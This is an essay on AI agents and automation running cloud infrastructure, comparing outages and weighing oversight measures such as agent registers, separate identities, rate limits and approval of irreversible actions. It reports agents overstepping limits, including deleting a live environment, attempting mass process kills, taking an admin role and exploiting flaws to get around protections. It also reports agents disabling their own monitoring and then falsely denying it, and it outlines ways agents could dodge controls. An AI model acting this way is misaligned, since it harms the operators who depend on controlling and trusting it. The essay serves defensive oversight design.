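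AWS has also published a design in which an agent prepares repairs but doesn't deploy them. Kiro receives a description of the problem, edits the code or the CloudFormation template, and submits the result as a pull request. The deployment system makes the change only after a developer has reviewed it. Kiro runs without any prompts in this design, so the protection comes from the review of the finished change. The reviewer sees the change the agent proposes, unlike a colleague who approves only a task or a login.

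This would have given someone a chance to stop the replacement of Cost Explorer's environment, but would not have guaranteed it. A small edit to a CloudFormation template can cause AWS to delete a resource and create a new one, and a reviewer who sees one changed line may not realise this. The design also lets Kiro run commands freely while it prepares the repair. If the machine it runs on holds credentials for the live system, the agent can make the change directly, without the reviewer seeing it.

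## What the cases have in common, and how AI agents differ

The agent in the Cost Explorer outage used permissions that Amazon had given to an engineer, whereas Reddit's autoscaler used permissions that its builders had given it. The four questions about delegated authority make such different cases easier to compare. Google's Autopilot is the only case in the table where delegation worked well.

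| Case | What could the software do? | On what signal? | By whose grant? | How did people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Autopilot | Change a job's memory and processor limits and its number of tasks | Past usage, or the owner's own formula | The job's owner, sometimes only by not opting out | Owners could turn it off with a setting |
| Reddit, 2016 | Terminate and replace servers | A server missing from the register | Reddit's engineers | They stopped it in advance, but Puppet restarted it |
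| Google Cloud, 2019 | Stop network control programs at several sites | Maintenance at one site | Two settings and a bug | Engineers halted it after 76 minutes |
| Datadog, 2023 | Install any security update on any server | A daily schedule | An Ubuntu default that Datadog had left on | Datadog disabled it after the outage |
| UniSuper, 2024 | Delete one private cloud | The end of a one-year term | A blank field | Nobody did |
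| Amazon's DynamoDB, 2025 | Change and delete DNS records | A new plan | The team that designed it | Engineers switched it off within six hours |
| Cost Explorer, 2025 | Whatever the engineer's role allowed | A request to resolve an issue | The engineer's role, which the agent inherited | Amazon has not said |
| GitHub, 2026 | Add and remove copies of a service | Load on the service, but not on its sidecar | Whoever wrote the scaling policy | It had failed to act, so there was nothing to stop |

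Stopping the software rarely ended an outage, because the damage was usually complete by then. Reddit's autoscaler did its damage in 16 seconds, and Datadog's servers had all installed the patch more than four hours before anyone identified the cause. Halting the automation at Google prevented further harm but did not reverse the harm already done.

Off switches helped more when other automation was still making an outage worse. In October 2025, Amazon's engineers ended a wave of connection errors by turning off automatic failover, and Datadog's engineers switched off an autoscaler that was adding thousands of useless servers.

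### How authority drops out of sight

Datadog built a better process for updates but forgot to withdraw the old permission for automatic ones. Slack had a similar problem with a small program that kept its load balancers' lists of servers current. Laura Nolan, who used to work there, recalls in a podcast interview, The VOID's *Laura Nolan and Control Pain*, that one person wrote the program and it then "sat there never being updated". It contributed to a serious outage in May 2020.

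A fault caused by two settings in combination, as in Google's 2019 outage, is harder to find because neither setting looks wrong by itself. A wrong signal can also look harmless, as GitHub's did until the sidecar filled up.

Reddit's outage happened because another program turned automation back on after it had been switched off. Heroku also thought it had disabled the updates that took it down in 2025. Amazon's DynamoDB team knew its DNS automation well but had little practice working without it. In the Cost Explorer outage, the agent inherited an engineer's permissions.

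No single inspection would catch all of these. Reading configuration files will reveal a forgotten grant. To find a dangerous combination, someone has to compare settings that may belong to different teams. A loss of manual skill doesn't appear in any file, so people discover it when they try to do the work by hand.

### Cases in which nobody lost track

The phrase "lost track" implies that people once understood their software correctly. It fits Datadog fairly well, and it may fit GitHub if engineers there wrote the scaling policy before they added sidecars.

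It does not describe UniSuper or Google's 2019 outage, where nobody seems ever to have understood the situation correctly. The role in the Cost Explorer case was broader than expected, but Amazon has not said whether anyone had known how broad it was.

Reddit's engineers stopped their autoscaler because they knew what it would do during the migration. The DynamoDB team could have answered all four questions about its automation, apart from a bug in the code. In Microsoft's November 2026 outage, the health checks were probably right and the software rerouted traffic as its designers intended.

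Unnoticed delegation is broader than losing track, because it also covers authority that the responsible people never understood. But it clearly fits only four of the seven failures in the table: Google's, Datadog's, UniSuper's and Cost Explorer's. Better records of who had granted what authority would have done little to help the DynamoDB team, for example.

### A study of 189 incidents

Seven failures are a small sample. The VOID, a database of public reports about software incidents, contains a larger one. Companies usually publish such reports on their own websites, which, as Duo points out, makes the reports hard to find and common causes hard to look for. Courtney Nash, who runs the database, used it to study what automation does during incidents.

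Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, started with more than 10,000 reports. A search for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "retry storm" and "self-healing" reduced these to 459. Nash then coded the reports, which means reading them and labelling what they describe, and 189 remained in the final set. There were six codes:

- Automation detected the incident.
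- It contributed to the incident.
- It hindered the repair.
- It was part of the solution.
- People had to intervene manually.
- Automation was among the follow-up tasks.

Researchers who use this method, called thematic analysis, group the codes into broader themes and keep going back to the reports to refine both.

One incident can have several codes, and Datadog's outage arguably qualifies for all six. The automatic updates caused the problem, and monitoring detected it within minutes. A loop that retried thousands of times a minute hindered the repair, while automatic replacement quickly brought back web servers on Amazon's cloud. Hundreds of people worked on the recovery, and afterwards Datadog disabled the update channel. Nash describes automation's roles during an incident as "multiple, often competing".

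People had to intervene in about 140 of the 189 incidents that involved automation (75%). Nash also found that automation can unexpectedly make an incident worse and that people remain essential to resolving incidents.

The 75% figure shows that once a fault has grown into an incident worth reporting, people usually have to finish the repair. It is not the share of all faults that need human help, because the sample leaves out nearly all the faults that software handles alone. For example, nobody publishes a report when Kubernetes replaces a crashed copy of a website within seconds. The search terms on Nash's slides also do not include "autoscaler", "scheduler" or "failover", so the study may have missed some incidents like Reddit's.

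Nash blames what researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. A company that automates scaling expects its engineers to stop adding servers by hand, and they do. But when the number of servers drops, the engineers now have to find out whether something broke or the autoscaler removed some.

### What incident reports leave out

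Nearly all the cases in both Nash's sample and the table are failures, and the best-documented ones come from companies with the staff and willingness to explain them.

Hindsight adds a second distortion, because leaving automatic updates on looks careless once a reader knows that they brought down Datadog. A large company inherits many default settings, and a postmortem focuses on the one that did harm. Someone at Datadog who had tried to list the dangerous settings on 7 March 2023, the day before the outage, might have written down dozens of others first.

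Companies also write these reports about themselves. Google's first public account of the 2019 outage made an automated change sound like an engineer's mistake, and Amazon has not published its postmortem on Cost Explorer. Internal records may be incomplete too. *Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022) argues that root cause analysis can make people less likely to admit mistakes or mention things that could cause the next incident.

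Nobody counts the incidents that automation or people prevented. Outsiders know that Google's intermediary programs held back a worldwide flood of network changes only because Google's engineers happened to mention it. In *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, an episode of a Google podcast, Nash objects to postmortems that list "where we got lucky". She thinks what looks like luck is often an expert's work, and she would prefer companies to record what people did well.

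Nolan argues that everyday faults and very large outages come from different distributions, so a company cannot estimate the risk of a large outage by counting small ones. If she is right, a long run of successful small repairs by an AI agent is little evidence of how the agent will behave during a very large outage.

These gaps matter more for estimating how often failures happen than for understanding how they happen, since a program that can terminate hundreds of servers in 16 seconds is dangerous even if it does so only once.

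### Control loops and AI agents compared

Nash's talk lists ten requirements for software that works well alongside people, including that people can predict and direct it and that it makes its status and intentions obvious. A single control loop is easy to predict but does badly on most of the other requirements. AI agents tend to do well on those but are hard to predict.

The most obvious difference is that AI agents can take a wider range of actions. A Kubernetes autoscaler can only add or remove copies of a program. An agent that can run commands can do anything its credentials allow, in any order, and can write a new program if no existing command does the job.

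Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from running training jobs. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked both actions.

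The wide range of actions agents can take also makes them useful. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, cites Ashby's Law, a principle from the study of control systems that says the more states of a system a controller has to handle, the more complex the controller must be. An autoscaler's one response is to add copies, so it can't help with a fault that more copies won't fix. An agent could in principle deal with thousands of different faults.

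AI agents are harder to predict than conventional automation. An engineer can use a formula to calculate in advance what the Kubernetes autoscaler will do at 90% load, but no such formula exists for an agent. Hochstein worries most that agents pursue goals in ways that people would not. He cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get around internal protections. He writes that people would call this unreasonable if a colleague did it to finish a task. He expects more capable models to become harder to reason about, but offers no measurements to support this.

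Control loops are much less predictable together than alone. During the network fault behind Slack's 2021 outage, one autoscaling rule added servers while another removed them because their processors were mostly idle. Both rules were simple, and an engineer could have predicted what either would do alone. Slack also could not prepare new servers as fast as the autoscaler requested them.

Nolan, who wrote Slack's public account of that outage, says no person who knew about the network problem would have removed web servers in the middle of it. The autoscaling rules could not take the wider situation into account. An agent can read the incident channel, the network alarms and the list of maintenance under way, so it has a chance of recognising that idle processors are a symptom of the network problem. An agent in Puppet's place at Reddit could have checked whether someone had stopped the autoscaler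 on purpose.

Agents may also be easier to question. Nolan complains that engineers often have to search logs to learn what an automated system has done, because teams rarely build a good status screen for it. An engineer can ask an agent why it did something and get an answer in plain language, with links to the evidence if the designers require them, as in the Kiro team's triage system. The answer still needs checking. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring and that one had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

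Finally, an agent can ask for help. A control loop can trigger an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold, but someone must choose the threshold beforehand. The software that deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, a pension fund, had no way to check with anyone first, whereas an agent with the same task might have asked why live systems had an expiry date.

Some evidence suggests that agents do ask for human input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to seek approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

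### Agents as first responders

The Kiro team lets its agent investigate alarms but leaves repairs to people. Boris Tane, who is building a company to sell agents for this kind of work, wants to go much further. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that agents should respond to every alert first and wake an engineer only when they cannot solve the problem.

Tane argues that engineers' attention is scarce, so companies set alarms to wake them only when something is clearly wrong. They ignore weaker signals, such as slow requests getting 3% slower or a queue slightly longer than usual for the day. An agent can look into these very cheaply, so a company could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. Tane also argues that agents have sped up the writing of software so much that people can no longer diagnose the resulting faults fast enough to keep up.

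In his scheme, the agent closes false alarms and attaches its reasoning. For real alarms, it tests several explanations in parallel and fixes the problem if it can. Otherwise, it calls an engineer and hands over the evidence. The same system would also check each proposed change before release, for example to see whether a database update would lock a table that customers are using.

Tane is less clear about who approves a repair. His diagram of the process allows a fix through either "automation or pull request", but he writes that an investigation should end in a proposed change that an engineer accepts or rejects. The difference is important because an agent that only proposes changes doesn't need permission to alter live systems. He recommends a cautious start, in which a team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access to the relevant data and compares the agent's conclusions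 with the engineers' for two weeks.

Some companies already use agents to respond first when systems fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that handles failures in the systems that build and test the company's software. When an employee reported one evening that about 44 tests were not running, the agent traced the problem to a feature switched on that morning. These systems are a sensible place to start using agents because a mistake would mostly inconvenience Anthropic's own engineers.

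Other plans are bolder. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a product from the start-up NeuBird AI that makes an agent the incident commander, the role that directs the response to an outage. NeuBird's president says that a large technology company needed a week to roll out a security patch, and that the agent can cut this to seconds, subject to the customer's approvals. This is a sales claim, and the speed may not be an advantage, since Datadog's outage came from a patch that skipped the company's usual slow rollout.

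Hochstein wrote his article partly in reply to Tane. He agrees that agents will resolve many incidents, and notes that this will require permission to act on live systems without asking. They disagree about incidents that are too complex for the agents. Tane expects an agent to recognise such an incident and call someone, but Hochstein fears that it will attempt a repair, make things worse and perhaps try again, delaying the arrival of human responders. The responders would then have to deal with the effects of every failed repair as well as the original fault. He can imagine them fighting agents that are still trying to fix the problem.

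Control loops have already caused milder versions of this. During Datadog's recovery, one loop flooded Amazon with requests for network interfaces while another kept adding servers that could not work without them. Each loop repeated the same action, so engineers only had to understand it once. An agent may try something different each time, so engineers would have to reconstruct each step. But an agent can also keep a readable record of what it tried and why, which would save them some of that work.

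Bainbridge's argument about practice is also an objection to Tane's plan. Tane says engineers will spend their attention on the problems a machine cannot solve, but they would then get the hardest cases without having worked on the easier ones. Nash says in the podcast episode about expertise that "the more AI we have, the more experts we need", and Tane does not explain how engineers will stay good at solving these problems.

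The two writers disagree about how reliably an agent can tell that a problem is beyond it, and neither has data on this. They also weigh small and large outages differently. Suppose an agent shortens 200 minor incidents a year by 40 minutes each, saving about 133 hours, but makes one major outage 20 hours longer. It still saves about 113 hours overall. But the company may be worse off if the minor incidents each affected a few users and the major one took down the whole service. By Nolan's argument, the company could not have judged from the 200 successes how likely the major outage was.

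Hochstein's scenario requires an agent that can act alone. If the agent can only propose changes, an engineer has a chance to stop a bad repair before it does harm. How well this works depends on how carefully engineers read the proposals.

### How approval habits change with experience

The most detailed data on this come from Anthropic and mainly concern Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. The February 2026 study covers millions of interactions. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before each action, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

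Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that with experience, people stop checking every step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

This is plausible, but other explanations could account for part of the pattern. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some people are changing a default they dislike. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the data cannot show how many of those turns anyone was watching.

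The agent also has more time to act between check-ins. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 article, users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The high approval rate is not alarming in itself, since most requests were probably harmless. But the difference suggests that users read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

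Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve an AI agent's actions. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without being told what the study measured, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model that reviewed each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

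The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers caught only six that the check let through. In this setting, adding a human reviewer to the check would have added about half a percentage point to the share of dangerous commands stopped. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, though, and an engineer whose own database is at stake would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

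By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had also written a standing rule that let it run some kinds of command without asking. Most of these rules covered general tools such as Python, and Anthropic considers allowing these tools almost equivalent to allowing any command. People write such a rule to get through a short stretch of tedious work, and it stays in a settings file afterwards, much as Datadog's update setting stayed in place.

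In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. The check suspends the broadest of these standing rules while it runs.

The figures may not carry over from programming to infrastructure. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A programmer who lets an agent edit files for 20 minutes can usually discard the changes if they are bad. A command on a live system takes effect immediately, so monitoring helps only if someone can react before the damage is done. Nolan recalls a faulty tool at Google that, within several seconds, in effect deleted the company's entire content delivery network, the servers that keep copies of files close to users. The tool discarded the encryption keys, which made the data useless.

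Irreversible actions are rare in Anthropic's wider data, which cover agents that other companies have built on its models. In a sample of nearly a million actions, about half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even when the automated check is on.

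## Oversight measures the cases support

When an engineer reviews an agent's high-stakes changes, other measures have to limit the number of those changes and the harm done by any bad change the engineer misses. We can roughly test each measure by checking which of the outages it would have prevented or shortened. But a measure that works on an autoscaler may fail on an AI agent, which can look for another way to reach its goal.

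### A register of agents

A register lists every agent a company runs. Each entry names an owner and records, in advance, the answers to the four questions about delegated authority. An early proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), calls such an entry an agent card. The card could also include the goals the user has set and any previous incidents. The paper suggests this information may matter most where banks or cloud providers run their own agents internally.

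A register would have helped Datadog the most, provided it covered ordinary automation too. Datadog's engineers needed more than five hours to identify the automatic upgrades, and an entry reading "installs security patches on all servers, in every region, from 06:00 UTC" might have saved most of that time. A register would not have helped UniSuper, because nobody at Google knew about the expiry date and so nobody could have entered it. A company can partly solve this problem by having software compile the register from existing credentials and schedules.

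The main drawback of a register is upkeep. An outdated register can be worse than none, because an engineer who finds no entry may conclude that no agent is involved. Agents also start other agents, some of which run for only a few minutes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running copy of an agent an ID, which could link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

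Some agents will still be missing from the register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace them. Investigators put distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the AI vendor searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, simple versions of this method worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection.

### A separate identity

In the Cost Explorer outage, Kiro used an engineer's role, so its requests looked the same to AWS as the engineer's own. A separate identity would have given Kiro its own credentials and permissions, along with a link to the engineer it was working for. Amazon could then have let the engineer delete live environments without letting Kiro do so, which would probably have prevented the outage. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from NIST, the US government's standards agency, recommends separate identities and warns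 that people commonly share their own credentials with agents instead.

The hard part is deciding what the new identity may do. An autoscaler needs the same few permissions every day, but an agent's work varies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. A company that tires of refused requests may copy the engineer's permissions to the agent, which would give the company better records but no more protection.

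NIST warns that agents can find credentials that people have left behind and use them to gain more access. The log would then attribute the agent's actions to the wrong person or program, so companies need to remove these credentials before they can rely on separate identities to trace what agents did.

Standards for all this are at an early stage. The paper by Booth and colleagues is a NIST proposal for a project that would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST followed it in October with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

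### Permissions that expire

Permissions can expire at the end of each task, so that an agent has to ask again for the next one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, easily reversed work. For critical infrastructure, it would grant access only when a task requires it and only for as long as the task lasts.

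If Datadog's permission for automatic updates had expired every year, someone would have had to renew it after the company built its better process. That person might have renewed it out of habit, but would at least have known it existed. Expiry went wrong at UniSuper because the private cloud itself had an end date, and software deleted it. When a permission expires, the agent should lose its power to make changes, but everything it manages should keep running.

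Short-lived credentials also make a company dependent on the service that issues them. The AWS service that issues temporary credentials had errors for about an hour and a half on the night of the DynamoDB outage, and for about as long the next morning. A company whose engineers needed new credentials every hour could have been locked out of its own systems during a repair.

Expiry achieves little if an agent can renew its own permission, and engineers will be tempted to allow this for tasks that run overnight. It also doesn't protect against fast mistakes. Reddit's autoscaler did its damage in 16 seconds, before even a five-minute permission would have expired. Expiry works best against forgotten or stolen credentials. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on keeping such tokens from attackers.

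### Limits enforced by the system acted upon

A limit built into the system that an agent acts on works even if the agent ignores an instruction, such as one not to delete anything. Google's later rule against stopping jobs at several sites at once would have prevented its 2019 outage, and the Cost Explorer outage would not have happened if AWS had blocked the agent from deleting a live environment. Such limits also help when an outsider tricks an agent into misusing valid credentials, for example through instructions hidden in a document.

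Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to specify which operations an agent can perform, such as reading certain rows of a database, as well as which tools it can use. They point out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to do this. An agent gets access to all of a tool or none of it, so the engineers who run the database have to build the limit into the database. When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, it should also limit the permissions it passes on to those for that part.

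Each team then has to write and maintain its own rules, and staff need a way around them in an emergency. An agent may also find permitted actions that have the same effect as a forbidden one, such as overwriting every row with blanks in a database it cannot delete. A rule about the result, such as "no single change may remove more than 1% of the data", is harder to write than a list of forbidden commands but harder to get around.

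### Rate limits on actions

A cap on how many servers the autoscaler could terminate per minute would have given Reddit's engineers time to stop it. The cap would not have helped UniSuper, because a single deletion removed its private cloud. It would also slow the response when hundreds of servers really have failed.

When a company runs many agents, it has to cap their combined actions on its servers, not just the actions of each agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that one agent rapidly moving resources may be harmless, while a vast number doing the same could overload a system. If 50 agents may each restart 2% of the servers per hour, together they could restart every server within an hour. Google's intermediary programs apply a combined cap to network changes.

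The cap also has to account for how much each action affects. An agent limited to ten deletions an hour could delete ten files or ten folders with a million files in each.

### A stop that other automation cannot reverse

Reddit's engineers stopped their autoscaler, but Puppet restarted it. If they had instead withdrawn the autoscaler's permission to terminate servers, restarting it would have done no harm. Likewise, the safest way to stop an agent is to cancel its credentials and let only people restore them. Ending the agent's process is also useful, but another control loop may restart it.

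Sub-agents complicate this because they may hold their own credentials. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel permissions along the whole chain of delegation, automatically if monitoring detected suspicious behaviour. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents and people, so that a service could shut out every agent at once without blocking people. This depends on agents using their own channel.

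Stopping an agent partway through a job can also cause damage. In October 2025, some of Amazon's Redshift databases stayed unusable because an automated process got stuck halfway through replacing their machines. Engineers need to know which tasks they can interrupt safely and what to do about the others. They should also check that the agent is still stopped an hour later, since Puppet took up to 30 minutes to reverse a change.

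### Recovery access

During Google's 2019 outage, engineers' diagnostic tools had to compete for the congested network. Amazon's customers had a similar problem in October 2025. Many could not sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 AM, and none could open a support case until 2:40 AM. The support site had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass the system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with wrong information, so the site blocked legitimate customers.

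Engineers need a way into the system that does not depend on the normal network, login or tools. Such access would probably have shortened Google's outage. But an emergency account is easy to forget because people rarely use it, and its sweeping permissions make it dangerous if an agent gains access to it. Someone has to guard it and test it regularly.

A company that relies on agents for diagnosis also needs to know what the agents depend on. Somarouthu explains that the Kiro team's triage agent runs on Kiro's own command-line tool, which sends its requests to AI models through the same service the agent investigates. Unless the team keeps a separate route to a model, a complete failure of that service could also disable the agent.

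### Logs that record the reason

An ordinary log might show that a role terminated a server at 02:14. A better one would also show the alarm or request that led to the termination and the rule that allowed it. At Datadog, an entry such as "network component restarted by automatic update" would have pointed engineers to the cause within minutes, if they could have found the entry while their monitoring was failing.

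A control loop acts on a measurement and a rule, and an engineer can check both. An agent's stated reason for acting is text written by a language model, and Tomašev and colleagues caution that such text does not always match what happened inside the model. Engineers should treat the stated reason as something to investigate and have other software record the facts, including the request, the data the agent read and the commands it ran. The agent must not be able to edit this record. Booth and colleagues ask how to make logs of both actions and intent tamper-proof, but leave the question open.

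Detailed logs take up space and can expose private data. NIST adds that they often contain unprotected passwords and access keys. Live monitoring avoids some of this because it can block an action without storing anything. However, *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that live monitoring may be best suited to clear rules, because it has to make each decision immediately. Investigators also still need logs to find out why an agent made a bad choice.

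### Practice by hand

Amazon's engineers had rehearsed repairs to DynamoDB's DNS records only with tools that needed working automation. A drill with the automation switched off would probably have shortened the DynamoDB outage. After its 2019 outage, Google Cloud promised to extend its regular disaster tests to cover similar failures.

Drills show whether people can cope with a rare emergency, but they don't replace everyday practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent would normally do, and accept that this is slightly inefficient. If an agent handled 200 alarms a month and engineers took one in 20, at 40 minutes each, they would spend less than seven hours a month on them. The researchers also worry that junior staff will lose the routine tasks they learn from, because companies are most likely to give those tasks to agents. They propose assigning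 juniors tasks slightly beyond their current skill, with help from an agent that gradually does less.

Running these drills on a live system can cause an outage. Agents may also change a system so often that last quarter's manual procedure no longer works.

### Why nobody can approve every action

An average Borg cluster received 3,360 new jobs an hour in 2019. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each job's placement, a single cluster would need 28 people approving jobs without a break. An agent works more slowly than Borg, but approving 1,000 agent actions a day at the same pace would still take more than eight hours.

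Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because people pay less attention as requests become routine. This happened to Anthropic's testers. NIST calls it consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which a thief sends so many login prompts to a victim's phone that the victim eventually taps "approve". An agent can have the same effect without bad intent, just by asking often.

Approval can also serve mainly to assign blame. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has no real control over a decision but takes responsibility when it goes wrong. An engineer who approves 1,000 actions a day is in that position. The researchers recommend letting an agent work without interruption on safe, familiar tasks and requiring a written justification when the situation is uncertain. They also want to know how many agents one person can reliably oversee, which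 probably depends on the work.

### Approving only irreversible actions

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's wider sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need eight approvals a day. At ten minutes each, an engineer could review them in 80 minutes. The share may well be higher in infrastructure, but reviewing only irreversible actions would still take much less time than reviewing every action. Requiring approval for these actions would have given someone a chance to stop the Cost Explorer deletion, and the UniSuper deletion too if the rule had applied to all software.

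An agent trying to finish its task should not decide which of its own actions are irreversible. Someone else has to decide, and the answer can depend on the circumstances. Replacing one of Reddit's application servers did little harm, but replacing a third of its cache servers overloaded the databases. Stopping a job is normally easy to reverse, but when Google's software stopped every copy of the network control programs at several sites, their configuration data was lost.

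Companies can also make more actions reversible. If Google's software had switched UniSuper's private cloud off and kept the data for another week, the members' complaints would have revealed the mistake in time to switch the cloud back on. This would have required an extra week of storage. Chan and colleagues describe more general tools for undoing an agent's actions, including software that returns a system to a saved state. They warn that people may supervise agents less carefully if they expect to be able to undo mistakes.

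NIST mentions another option, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the whole task. The person then makes one decision instead of dozens, and Anthropic's users rejected plans much more often than single requests. But a plan made at the start may not suit what the agent finds later, so any departure from it needs a new approval.

### An agent that may restart servers but not delete them

Suppose an online shop runs on AWS, with web servers, cache servers and an agent that responds to alarms. The agent's role lets it read logs and restart any server labelled "web". AWS blocks any request that a role doesn't allow, so the engineers don't need a separate rule against deleting servers. But the agent must not be able to change labels, or it could relabel a cache server as "web" and restart that too.

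Suppose a shop's web server stops responding, an agent restarts it, and it works again two minutes later. The restart doesn't need human approval, because even if the diagnosis was wrong, the shop has lost only a few requests and two minutes of one server's capacity.

Restarting all 40 servers at once would take the shop offline, however. While $n$ servers are restarting, the load on each of the others is

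$$60\% \times \frac{40}{40 - n}$$

The load on the remaining servers is 63% of their capacity with two servers out, 89% with 13 out and 120% with 20 out. The engineers therefore limit the agent to restarting two servers at a time. It can still restart the whole group in 40 minutes.

The engineers also have to define "restart" precisely. On Amazon's cloud, a disk inside the physical machine keeps its data through a reboot but loses it if someone stops the server and starts it again. If the role allowed stopping and starting, the agent could destroy data without deleting a server. A restart could also lead to a deletion, because a rebooting server may fail its health check and the autoscaler may then terminate it. The health check therefore has to tolerate a server being unavailable for two minutes.

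If restarting doesn't help, the agent may conclude that a server needs replacing. It then posts its evidence, and an engineer decides whether to delete the server. If the agent makes 50 restarts and two such requests a week, engineers make two decisions instead of 52.

A role like this would have helped during Datadog's outage, in which restarted servers kept their data and replaced ones lost it. An agent with this role could have restarted servers but not replaced them, although an engineer would have had to raise the cap to let it restart so many.

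### What has been tested

Companies have used most of these measures with conventional automation, but few have published results for agents.

| Measure | Conventional automation | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Datadog searched for similar update channels after its outage | Proposed |
| Separate identity | In use, for example by Amazon's autoscaling service | Early products; NIST plans a demonstration |
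| Expiring permissions | In use, but not everywhere | Proposed for critical infrastructure |
| Limits enforced by the system acted upon | In use at Google | The Kiro team's agent has read-only access |
| Rate limits on actions | Held back a worldwide flood of changes at Google | Proposed |
| Stop that other automation cannot reverse | Amazon kept its DNS automation off for days | Proposed |
| Recovery access | Google regularly tests its emergency tools | No published test |
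| Logs with reasons | Common only in part | In use by the Kiro team |
| Practice by hand | Google runs disaster tests | Proposed |
| Approval of every action | Impractical at Borg's pace | Tested by Anthropic, with poor results |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | No published test | Recommended, but not compared with other rules |

The best evidence is for rate limits and for limits enforced by the system that the automation acts on. Google used both in its intermediary programs, and serious network incidents became much rarer, though Google could not prove that the programs were the reason. The automation these programs handled was also not trying to get around them. The evidence for the Kiro team's limits and logs comes from the team itself.

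### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) will legally require some human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Companies that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires automatic logs. It does not require a person to approve every action an infrastructure system takes.

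These rules will probably cover few of the agents that companies use to run cloud services. According to the Act's introductory text, a safety component protects infrastructure from physical harm, or protects people and property, but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. An agent that restarts servers or edits DNS records would probably not qualify, even if a mistake could take thousands of websites offline.

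The EU AI Act's duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 14 will not explicitly require a stop that other software cannot reverse, which Reddit's engineers lacked.
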